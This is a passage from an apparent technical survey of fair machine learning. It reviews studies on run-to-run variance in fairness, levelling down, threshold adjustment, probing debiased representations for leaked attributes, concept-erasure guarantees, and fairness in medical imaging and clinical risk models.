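Neural networks start from random parameters and process the training examples in random order. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated which of these makes fairness vary between training runs. They trained a small network to predict income from ACS data and measured the average of the gaps between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates.

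Fifty runs differed only in their starting parameters, and another 50 differed only in the order of the training examples. The order accounted for nearly all the variation in fairness. When two runs used the same order, their fairness gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they had the same starting parameters but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. Two other tasks, predicting employment and recognising smiles in CelebA, gave similar results. Overall performance varied much less than fairness did.

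Predictions for small groups are more sensitive to the latest training updates. High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the model changed its predictions for almost twice as large a share of them as of any other group. A few changed predictions in a small group can noticeably move its true-positive rate while barely affecting overall accuracy.

Ganesh and colleagues tested how quickly the order of training data takes effect by continuing to train 1,000 saved models on the same sequence of batches. The models had different histories, but their fairness gaps converged within about one pass through the data. They could also control the gap by choosing the order. When the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, a single pass made a plain model about as fair as established debiasing methods did. An order with three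 low-earning women for every high-earning one widened the gap, even in models trained with a penalty for violating equalized odds.

The gaps at different points late in one run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps in 200 separate runs. This suggests that a developer can estimate how much the gap varies between runs by saving the model after each of the last passes through the training data, without training it again from scratch. The researchers kept the split between training and test data fixed, so this estimate leaves out the variation that a different split would add.

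Fairness can vary between training runs even when the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, is fixed. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) repeated training runs with the same seed, data, software and hardware. Across 22 debiasing techniques and five baselines, fairness differed by up to 12.6% between such runs. The resulting models can differ because of how the software carries out its calculations. For instance, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

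According to Qian's 2022 poster on the study, 53 of 154 debiasing experiments increased the variation in fairness compared with the baseline, and 15 of the 22 techniques worsened at least one measure of bias. In one example, a model's disparate impact was 17.9% on the first run and 20.4% on the second. A US legal case had used a threshold of 20%, so the same code would have passed on only one of the two runs.

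Variation on this scale makes small differences between methods hard to establish. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points from run to run, as it did for a single adversary in the tweet experiments. With n runs of each of two methods, the standard error of the difference between their average gaps is

4 × √(2/n)

With ten runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 1.8 points, so a true difference of 2 points could easily go undetected. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 32 runs of each method. Reporting only the best run is worse, because if the gaps follow a normal distribution, the smallest of 50 will on average be about 9 points below the mean, a larger reduction than most debiasing methods achieve.

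### Levelling down

Most of these benchmarks report average accuracy and the gap between groups, but these two measures can hide levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is the expected result of requiring equality and otherwise making the model as accurate as possible.

In the loan example, changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. To equalise true-positive rates, the lender would therefore usually approve a few more borderline applicants in group B and reject a few in group A. Some good borrowers in group A would then lose their loans, even though rejecting them helps nobody in group B.

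According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, this won't happen if the search for the best model fails or if the model isn't flexible enough to treat the groups differently. Large neural networks usually are flexible enough, because they can often infer the group from the input.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), by Zietlow and colleagues, reports an even worse outcome on photographs of faces. Existing fairness methods narrowed the gaps by lowering performance for every group, including the disadvantaged ones, with the largest losses in the groups that had done best. A developer could have improved some groups' results without harming any other by going back to plain training.

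The CelebA results in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* show how much overall accuracy can fall. The task was to predict whether a face was labelled attractive, with sex as the attribute. Five penalties reduced the gap in positive predictions from 51.7 points to between 0.5 and 4.0, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to between 62% and 66%. Always guessing the more common label would have been right about 51% of the time. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates differ this much, and a weaker penalty would have reduced accuracy less. The paper gives only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether it fell for women, men or both.

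### Adjusting thresholds after training

All three families compete with a simpler method recommended by Hardt and colleagues, which is to train an ordinary model and then give each group its own cut-off. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether more elaborate methods do better in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt helped invent the method they defend, but the test was unusually thorough.

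"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to threshold adjustment in two ways. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until error rates were exactly equal, but allowed other methods to leave a small gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could win just because its model's scores were more accurate.

To correct for differences in the permitted gap between groups, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to adjust thresholds for any limit r on that gap. Their method solves a linear program, which computers can do quickly. For each group, it chooses a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate that the model's scores can achieve together. The chosen rates give the fewest errors overall while keeping each rate within r of the same rate in every other group. Exactly equal error rates may require random decisions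 for some applicants, but a limit such as 0.05 can make randomness unnecessary.

A step called unprocessing corrects for differences between the underlying models. Suppose a fairness-constrained model has an accuracy of 88% and a gap of 0.02 between groups, while a plain model has 91% and 0.10. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing sets new thresholds for each group that make the constrained model as accurate as possible, ignoring the gap. If its accuracy rises only to 90%, its scores are less informative than the plain model's. Adjusting the plain model's thresholds to reach a gap of 0.02 should then give an accuracy above 88%.

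Cruz and Hardt's main tests compared four racial groups on five ACS tasks, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. For each task they trained 1,000 models, made up of 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms, with randomly chosen settings. The algorithms were four ordinary kinds of model, including neural networks and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), used alone or combined with one of five fairness methods. The fairness methods included Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and Zemel and colleagues' clustering method. They then took the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to meet a range of limits.

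On every task, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every size of gap, within statistical uncertainty. The result also held in a comparison of only Black and white people, and on a sixth dataset of medical expenses. The adjustment also took little compute, whereas training gradient boosting with the reduction took about ten times as long as normal training.

On three of the five tasks in this test, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. The benefit came from more accurate scores, however, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the methods' extra computing time may partly explain it.

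An earlier theorem by Hardt and colleagues gives a reason to expect such results. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably comes that close on large tables, so the theorem should apply well there. Others have constructed cases where adjusting thresholds is far from the best method, but such cases didn't arise in these datasets.

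In one published comparison, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, threshold adjustment did worse than the paper's own penalty. On Adult, adjusting thresholds reduced the gap in true-positive rates to 2.1 points, but accuracy fell to 80.3%. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reached a similar gap with accuracy 3 points higher. The loss of about 5 points from adjusting thresholds looks too large to be inherent in the method. High-earning women make up under 4% of the people in Adult, so closing the original 8.4-point gap means correctly identifying more of them, equal to about 0.3% of the dataset. Even if each of these came with two false positives, accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 points. The paper's version of threshold adjustment may have imposed stricter conditions than equal true-positive rates.

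Threshold adjustment can also fail when used carelessly. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used threshold-adjustment program to eight tests based on seven data sources. The gap in positive predictions narrowed in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it was initially above 0.2, but widened in three of the four where it was initially below 0.05. The study compared adjustment only with no intervention, so it does not show whether a training method would have done better.

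Most of the failures with large initial gaps came from how Narla measured or applied the method. The test data for Compas included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single decision could determine the largest gap between groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the program had chosen thresholds on the training data, which the model had learned almost perfectly. The gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363, but choosing the thresholds on separate data reduced it to 0.007. Adjusting a model that is already nearly fair is still risky, because there is little to gain and the new thresholds may fit noise in the data.

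For equalized odds on large tabular datasets, training-time methods have not shown an advantage over adjusting a good model's thresholds. Cruz and Hardt did not test adversarial training or disentanglement, and they left images and text for future work. There is some evidence for training-time correction on images. Troxell and colleagues' correction layer gave better accuracy on CelebA when they trained the network with it than when they applied the correction only afterwards. A lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's group when making decisions can't set separate thresholds. It has to look for a model that is fair without them, and comparing that model with one that uses separate thresholds shows how much accuracy the lender loses because of the restriction.

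## Whether the attribute is really gone

A lender barred from using an applicant's group in its decisions may also want to know whether its model infers the group from other inputs. The benchmarks so far can't settle this because they measure only predictions. The usual check is to audit the representation itself.

### Auditing with a fresh probe

The auditor freezes the debiased encoder and computes representations for people whose attribute is known. The auditor then trains a new classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute from some of these representations and tests it on the rest. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the attribute has leaked. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, which is 67% on the Adult training data and 50% when the groups are equally large.

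If a probe can predict the attribute from the representation, the representation still contains information about it. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better probe might succeed. A probe's accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on the leakage.

The training adversary's failure is even weaker evidence that the attribute is gone. Suppose one number in the representation is positive for men and negative for women. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder can flip the sign. The adversary's guesses are then all wrong until it relearns the rule, after which the encoder can flip the sign back. The adversary may be right about half the time on average, but a fresh probe trained on any frozen version of the encoder would classify everyone correctly.

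The type of probe matters too. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each equally often 1 or −1, which always match for men and always differ for women. Either number alone reveals nothing about gender. A logistic regression trained on both ends up guessing, while a small neural network can learn to compare the signs and be right every time. Accuracy also doesn't show how much effort a probe needs to reach a given performance, so *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) also reports a description length, which is larger when more effort is needed.

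The probe's data can also make an attribute seem present when the representation doesn't encode it. If 80% of the happy tweets in a dataset are in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones are in another, a representation that encodes only mood lets a probe guess the dialect with 80% accuracy. An auditor can avoid this by training and testing the probe on data in which the label and the attribute are independent.

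### What the adversary missed in text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, audited adversarial training on tweets. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes to be removed were race (inferred mainly from dialect), gender and age. The groups were equally large, so chance accuracy was 50%.

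During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. A fresh probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, was more accurate. The table gives its accuracy and, for comparison, that of a network trained from the start to predict the attribute.

| Task and attribute | Probe after plain training | Probe after adversarial training | Network trained on the attribute |
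|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 83.9% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 83.9% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error of these figures is about half a point, so chance can't explain the results. The adversary removed more than half of the detectable information about race in the emoji task but very little about gender. The probe's accuracy in the emoji task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that weren't used in the adversarial training, so an audit that reuses the training data can understate the leakage.

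Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not hidden the attribute even in the tweets it was trained on. Probes trained and tested on those tweets were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time. Tweets that at least nine of ten probes identified correctly tended to contain rarer words, which appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to neutralise them. But most of the leakage came from the layer that combines the words. When they joined that layer from a plain network to the word vectors of a debiased one, a probe recovered race with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination.

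Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. In the emoji task, five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Larger adversaries reduced leakage for gender but had no effect for race. When the training data linked race to the emojis, larger adversaries increased leakage, with probe accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%, compared with 60.6% for the standard adversary.

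### Balanced images that still reveal gender

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing the data is enough to keep gender out of a model. (The lead author, Tianlu Wang, is not the Wang who created CIFAR-10S.) They used two image collections, COCO for recognising objects and imSitu for recognising actions, and discarded images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. Their probe received the model's output scores, which can't contain more information than the hidden layers they come from.

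The table gives the probe's accuracy at predicting gender, where chance is 50%, and the model's F1 score, which combines the share of true labels it finds with the share of its predictions that are correct.

| | COCO, probe | COCO, F1 | imSitu, probe | imSitu, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.5% | 53.8 | 76.9% | 40.1 |
| With an adversary | 64.9% | 52.5 | 62.7% | 37.9 |
| Balanced data | 63.2% | 42.9 | 74.8% | 33.9 |
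| Balanced data with an adversary | 54.9% | 39.0 | 57.5% | 30.4 |

After balancing, the true labels revealed almost nothing about gender: a probe given only those labels predicted it correctly 53% to 54% of the time. The models trained on the balanced data still revealed gender much more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use unlabelled content in the images. For instance, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a model that associates children with cooking will still predict cooking more often for women.

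The adversary offered a better trade-off than balancing. It lowered F1 by 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu, whereas balancing lowered it by 10.9 and 6.2, largely because balancing left far fewer training images. Even with a rectangle blacked out around every person in COCO, the probe still scored 64.0%, and F1 fell to 41.8. Much of the information about gender was evidently in the surroundings, and it is hard to remove without also removing the objects the model has to recognise.

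The choice of probe mattered little here. On the plain COCO model, a single-layer probe reached 68.8%, and deeper ones reached between 70.5% and 71.0%. A quarter of the training data was enough to reach 68.5%.

### Eight methods retested

Other methods besides adversarial training also leak the attribute. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six sets of personal records, including Adult, Compas and the German credit data. They trained each method at eleven strengths, from ignoring fairness to ignoring the label. They chose the probe with software that searches through many kinds of classifier and their settings, rather than by hand.

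At the higher strengths, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance for the four methods that add random noise to the representation or round it to a few values, including the fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues. The other four methods produce exact, continuous numbers, and the probe stayed well above chance for them at many or all strengths. These included gradient reversal, a maximum mean discrepancy penalty and a common software version of Zemel and colleagues' clustering method.

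Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If every layer of a network gives different outputs for different inputs, no layer destroys information. Suppose an encoder shrinks the difference between men and women in some number from 1 to 0.001. A weak probe may miss it, but a probe that multiplies the number by 1,000 recovers it completely. Rounding to two decimals, or adding noise much larger than 0.001, would remove most or all of it.

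The theorem proves less than it may seem to, because a real layer can destroy information by multiplying an input by zero or by squeezing many numbers into a few. It also doesn't cover ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. The experiments are stronger evidence, since an adversarially trained network with ReLU also leaked the attribute. The success of the noisy and rounded methods calls for some caution too, because at the highest strength the label no longer counts, so an encoder can hide the attribute by encoding nothing.

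Of the eight methods, the adversarial one had the best trade-off between accuracy and equal predictions on Compas, but the probe could still recover race from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when label and attribute are correlated, a poor classifier can look fair because it predicts the label too weakly to reproduce the difference between the groups. In that case, equal predictions don't show that the attribute has been removed from the representation.

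### Whether leakage matters

How much leakage matters depends on who will use the representation. If a company sells the representation to buyers it doesn't trust, as in the case LAFTR was designed for, any leakage can do harm. A buyer could use a probe for the attribute as a decision rule. The probe for race in the mentions task is right 63.1% of the time, so with groups of equal size, such a rule would favour one group by 2 × 63.1 − 100 = 26.2 percentage points.

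If the lender uses only its own classifier, the attribute may be present without affecting any decision. Some leakage is also unavoidable when base rates differ between groups, because anything that predicts the label well reveals something about the group. For this reason, Parikh and colleagues argue that being able to recover the attribute does not by itself explain unfair results.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured how closely hiding the attribute is related to equal treatment. They used the tweets from the tests of diverse adversaries, and online biographies in which the task was to predict a person's profession and the attribute was gender. The table gives the probe's accuracy and the typical gap in true-positive rates across classes, averaged over five runs.

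| Method | Tweets, probe | Tweets, gap (points) | Biographies, probe | Biographies, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Diverse adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Adjusted sampling (FairBatch) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Attribute given to the network (Gate) | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive loss | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

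Shen and colleagues' contrastive loss pulls together examples with the same label and mixes examples from different groups. It hid the attribute best by far, but its gap on the biographies was slightly larger than that of plain training. Gate, which explicitly uses the attribute, had one of the smallest gaps on both datasets. The correlation between hiding the attribute and equal treatment was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies.

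Those correlations depend on which methods Shen and colleagues included, and Gate was bound to weaken them. They also compare two different goals, because hiding the attribute from everybody's representation guarantees equal rates of positive predictions, while the gap in the table concerns true-positive rates. A second version of the contrastive loss aimed at class-conditional invariance, which matches that measure, but on the tweets it had a larger gap (15.9 points) and leaked more (80.1%). The proofs still hold for complete removal, but the experiments show that partial removal doesn't reliably predict how a classifier will treat people.

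### Parity that relies on the attribute

A network may even need the attribute to treat groups equally. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that deep networks trained for demographic parity often achieve it through a form of race or gender awareness. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from inside the network.

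To show how this can work, they built a network with two heads on a shared representation, one predicting the label and the other the protected attribute. After training, they merged the heads so that the result satisfied demographic parity. Suppose two loan applicants both have a repayment score of 0.50, and the second head scores their resemblance to group A at 0.9 and 0.1. If the merged score is the repayment score minus 0.2 times the group score, the applicants' final scores are 0.32 and 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.40, only the second applicant gets a loan, because the network classifies that applicant as a member of group B. If both heads are weighted sums of the same features, the merged head is one too, so the finished network has the same structure as an ordinary single-head classifier.

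Lohaus and colleagues found that this construction closely approximates the decisions of networks trained for parity by existing methods. They could also reverse it by combining a fair network with the head that predicts the attribute, which recovered an unfair classifier with the best accuracy.

They argue that such networks treat people differently because of race or gender, and that this is likely to be unlawful disparate treatment under US law in many situations. A court might disagree, since the network never receives the attribute as an input. But one of the main reasons for choosing a training-time method over separate cut-offs is that the finished model makes its decisions without the applicant's group, and the argument weakens that reason. A model that infers the group and corrects for it is applying something close to separate cut-offs, but they are hidden and based on guesses.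 The worry is greatest for constraints and penalties on predictions, which do nothing to remove the attribute from the representation.

### Methods that offer guarantees

A failed probe can't prove that the attribute is gone, so some researchers have looked for methods with a mathematical guarantee. Each guarantee covers a particular kind of probe or depends on particular assumptions.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects against linear probes. It uses a formula to change the finished representations as little as possible while making the groups' averages equal. Any linear score then has the same average in every group. With cross-entropy or any other convex loss, the average loss within a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best probe that gives everybody the same score.

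The guarantee does not extend to non-linear probes. In the example with two numbers that match for men and differ for women, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a neural network could still tell every man from every woman. Shen and colleagues saw the same weakness in an older linear method, iterative null-space projection. After they applied it to the tweet data, a non-linear probe recovered dialect with 86.7% accuracy, only slightly below the 87.9% for plain training.

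*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to non-linear patterns. It converts each representation into 128 to 1,024 cosine features, averages them within each group, and removes the directions in which the averages differ. A straight direction among the cosine features corresponds to a curved function of the original numbers, so the method can remove patterns that LEACE misses. Stronger versions also equalise how the features spread and vary together.

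With unlimited data, KINDER guarantees that the chosen averages match across groups. Mogharabin and colleagues present this as independence that doesn't rely on any particular probe, which seems overstated. In the simplest version, it is LEACE's guarantee applied to the waves, and a non-linear probe could still find differences in them. Full independence requires that the chosen statistics determine each group's entire distribution, a much stronger condition, as the paper acknowledges. On tweets, the simplest version left 97.5% of the measured dependence on dialect. The second version left 69% and the third 43%, but they also changed the representation more.

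Erasure had mixed effects on predictions. On the tweets, the typical gap in true-positive rates was 17.5 points before erasure, 18.6 after LEACE and 14.1 after KINDER. On the biographies, averaged over three runs, it was 19.6 before erasure, 13.0 after LEACE and 14.3 after KINDER, although KINDER was more accurate (82.1% against 79.4%). The gap on the tweets grew slightly even though LEACE met its guarantee there, which fits the weak link Shen and colleagues found.

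Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev designed Fair Normalizing Flows (2022) to guard against every possible probe. The method gives each group its own reversible encoder and trains the encoders to produce the same distribution. Suppose credit scores follow a bell curve with mean 600 and standard deviation 50 in group A, and mean 550 and standard deviation 40 in group B. If each encoder subtracts its group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both groups end up with the same standard bell curve, and no probe can tell them apart. Because the encoders are reversible, the program can calculate the distributions exactly and use them to find the accuracy of the best possible probe.

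The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates of the original distributions. If group B's true mean were 560, its encoded scores would average 0.25 instead of 0, and the best probe would be right about 55% of the time. In tests by Parikh and colleagues, probes scored 0.52 on the Dutch census data after this method and 0.58 on Adult, compared with 0.50 for guessing on either dataset. The encoder also needs to know each person's group when the model is in use, which Cerrato and colleagues give as a reason for testing a different flow method. A lender would therefore face the same difficulty as with separate cut-offs.

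FARE, which Jovanović and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating whole distributions by sorting people into a limited number of cells and giving everyone in a cell the same representation. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 40%, 30% and 30% of group B. No classifier that uses these cells can produce an approval gap above 10 points, which is the gap from approving only the first cell. FARE estimates the shares from a sample, so its certified limit includes a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 people from each group, a single share is uncertain by about 3 points. The drawback is that a classifier can't distinguish between people in the same cell.

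Such a certificate applies only to the population that supplied the data, since Lechner and colleagues prove that no guarantee can cover every population. They point out that in university admissions the population may differ by university, programme and year. A lender with a certificate based on last year's applicants would need to check the shares again on this year's.

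## Results on patient and lending records and in products

A hospital that uses a model trained on another hospital's patients faces the same kind of population change that can invalidate a lender's fairness certificate. Medical imaging is a good field for studying this problem because several hospitals have released large collections of comparable X-rays. These X-rays may also contain several biases at once, whereas Jones and colleagues planted one bias at a time in their images.

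### Ten medical image datasets

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared plain training with ten other methods on ten public datasets, which ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race and skin type. Three of the methods were adversarial, including LAFTR and the method of Kim and colleagues, and two used disentanglement, including the method of Sarhan and colleagues. The others were resampling, separate heads for each group, Group DRO and two general techniques for making networks more robust. The benchmark included no fairness constraints or penalties on gaps between groups.

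Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models. They judged each method by its overall AUC, its AUC for the worst-off group, and the gap between the best and worst groups. They ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. No method was significantly better than plain training on any of the three measures. The same was true when they trained on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested on another's, or trained on one type of brain scan and tested on another. Some methods that ranked above plain training on familiar data ranked below it on new data.

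The methods may still differ in performance. With 11 algorithms and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, a standard test of this kind detects a difference only if two average ranks are about 3.4 places apart, so it could miss a small but consistent advantage. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps and doesn't use the attribute, had the best rank for overall and worst-group AUC, but it was not significantly better than plain training.

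Changing how plain models were selected made a clearer difference. Developers usually keep the model with the best overall AUC. Zong and colleagues also tried selecting the one with the best AUC for the worst-off group, as long as no other model was better for every group. This significantly improved results for that group without significantly lowering overall AUC. A hospital that has recorded its patients' attributes can select models this way without changing how it trains them.

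Zong and colleagues suggest that the debiasing methods failed because each suits a particular cause of bias. Resampling, for example, corrects for small groups but not for wrong labels or a disease that is harder to see in some patients. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows how much each cause contributes to the bias in a real dataset. They also argue that the right goal depends on the use. For diagnosis, they favour the best possible results for the worst-off group. Equality between groups matters more when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

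### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, had more success with debiasing at a single hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no disease. They compared plain training with resampling, Group DRO, parameter averaging and two adversarial methods, DANN (the gradient reversal method of Ganin and colleagues) and a class-conditional version of it. They mainly measured the gap between groups in the share of sick patients that a network missed.

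With plain training, this gap for enlarged hearts was 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and DANN could close it while keeping AUROC similar. Results were similar for other diseases and attributes, and for skin and eye images.

Yang and colleagues' results may differ from those of *MEDFAIR* partly because the studies used different measures. A model can rank patients equally well within each group but still miss more disease in one group because its scores are lower there. The AUC gap that Zong and colleagues used would not reflect this. Yang and colleagues also looked for the best trade-offs among all their trained models, whereas Zong and colleagues chose one model per method by a fixed rule.

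Among models trained to recognise X-rays without disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. This fits the proof that equalized odds generally conflicts with calibration. Models with smaller error-rate gaps also had worse average precision.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of task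 and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

Moving a classifier to new data can raise its error rate more for one group than for another. One plain network, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly labelled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford data. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI at outside sites.

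Adversarial removal did best on new data, where DANN had the smallest average gap of the six methods across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This is some of the best evidence that removing an attribute can help under distribution shift, but it is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Some are below 10⁻¹¹⁶, which a rank test on 42 results per method can't produce, so they probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of those results. The 42 combinations also aren't independent, because all the models were trained on the same Boston data.

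In the Boston data, models that revealed more about the attribute also had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in five examples. Shen and colleagues found no such link on tweets and biographies, but they compared very different methods, one of which deliberately used the attribute.

Larger models have similar problems. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a general-purpose model for chest X-rays had consistently larger gaps between groups than radiologists did. It missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients.

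Removing an attribute can also be the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a cause of some diseases, including breast cancer, and suggest that a model should rely on an attribute only as much as its true causal effect justifies. X-rays and diagnoses alone can't establish that effect, because a higher recorded rate of disease in one group could come from biology, poverty or the way doctors label images, and the data might look the same in each case.

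### Disentangling disease from demographics

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, by Sun, Li and Sun, tested a new disentanglement method in October 2026. One encoder feeds two small networks. The first produces a disease representation, and the second produces a demographic representation trained to predict age, sex and ethnicity. The developer discards the second network after training.

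Two penalties keep the representations separate. One reduces the covariance between their features among patients with the same diagnosis, so it doesn't penalize real differences in how common a disease is. The other compares distances between patients and is high when patients who are close together in one representation are also close in the other.

A contrastive loss then pulls together patients who have the same diagnosis but belong to different groups. Patients with the same disease can still have quite different X-rays, so the method learns three typical patterns for each diagnosis. The weight on a pair of patients is

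(similarity of their patterns) × (1 + share of the three attributes on which they differ)

For two patients with a similarity of 0.8, the weight is 0.8 if they match in age group, sex and ethnicity, and 1.6 if they differ in all three.

Sun and colleagues used 34,809 test images from CheXpert to compare eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The table gives percentages averaged over four diagnostic tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on sick patients and the accuracy on healthy ones.

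| | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83.8 | 76.4 | 15.4 | 6.0 |
| Group DRO | 82.1 | 75.0 | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| DANN | 81.8 | 74.1 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| FairREAD | 82.1 | 74.1 | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 83.4 | 75.5 | 10.9 | 5.0 |

The new method cut the equalized-odds gap by almost a third and lost about one point of balanced accuracy. Removing either part of the method widened the gap, to 14.3 points without the contrastive loss and 17.7 without the two penalties. But not every form of disentanglement helped. FairREAD, which separates the attributes and then adds them back for the final prediction, had the largest gaps. DANN, which had closed gaps in Boston, did not reduce the equalized-odds gap here.

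Most of the demographic information remained. A probe predicted sex with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after plain training, and the accuracy for age and ethnicity fell by only about 3 points each. Sun and colleagues emphasise their own measure, which compares how a representation arranges patients with how a network trained on demographics arranges them. That similarity fell by 59%, but the probe results show that an attribute can still be easy to recover after such a fall. All the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so it is unclear whether the gaps would stay smaller at another hospital.

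### Penalties on health records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested the third family, fairness penalties, on hospital and insurance records. The three databases covered 198,644 patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million insured Americans, and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. The study compared groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, with 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute in all.

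The penalties compared either the groups' average scores or their whole distributions of scores, and aimed for demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. Pfohl and colleagues tried each penalty at ten weights, on records much like those a hospital would use. With few exceptions, raising the weight on an equalized-odds or equal-opportunity penalty steadily worsened predictions for every group, which is known as levelling down. It also tended to make the predicted risks less accurate as probabilities.

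In a test on predicting readmission at Stanford, the strongest penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes increased the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069 instead of reducing it. In another test, an equal-opportunity penalty almost eliminated differences in scores between age groups but greatly reduced AUROC for every group.

Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects, and a few improved results for some groups. In the readmission test, one penalty raised AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. However, the test set contained only about 780 Black patients, an estimated 45 of whom were readmitted, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the improvement could still be due to chance.

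Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that constraints with Lagrange multipliers might do less damage than penalties with fixed weights. A follow-up, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), examined methods that aim to help the worst-off group and concluded that doing better than standard training may require more data or less noisy data.

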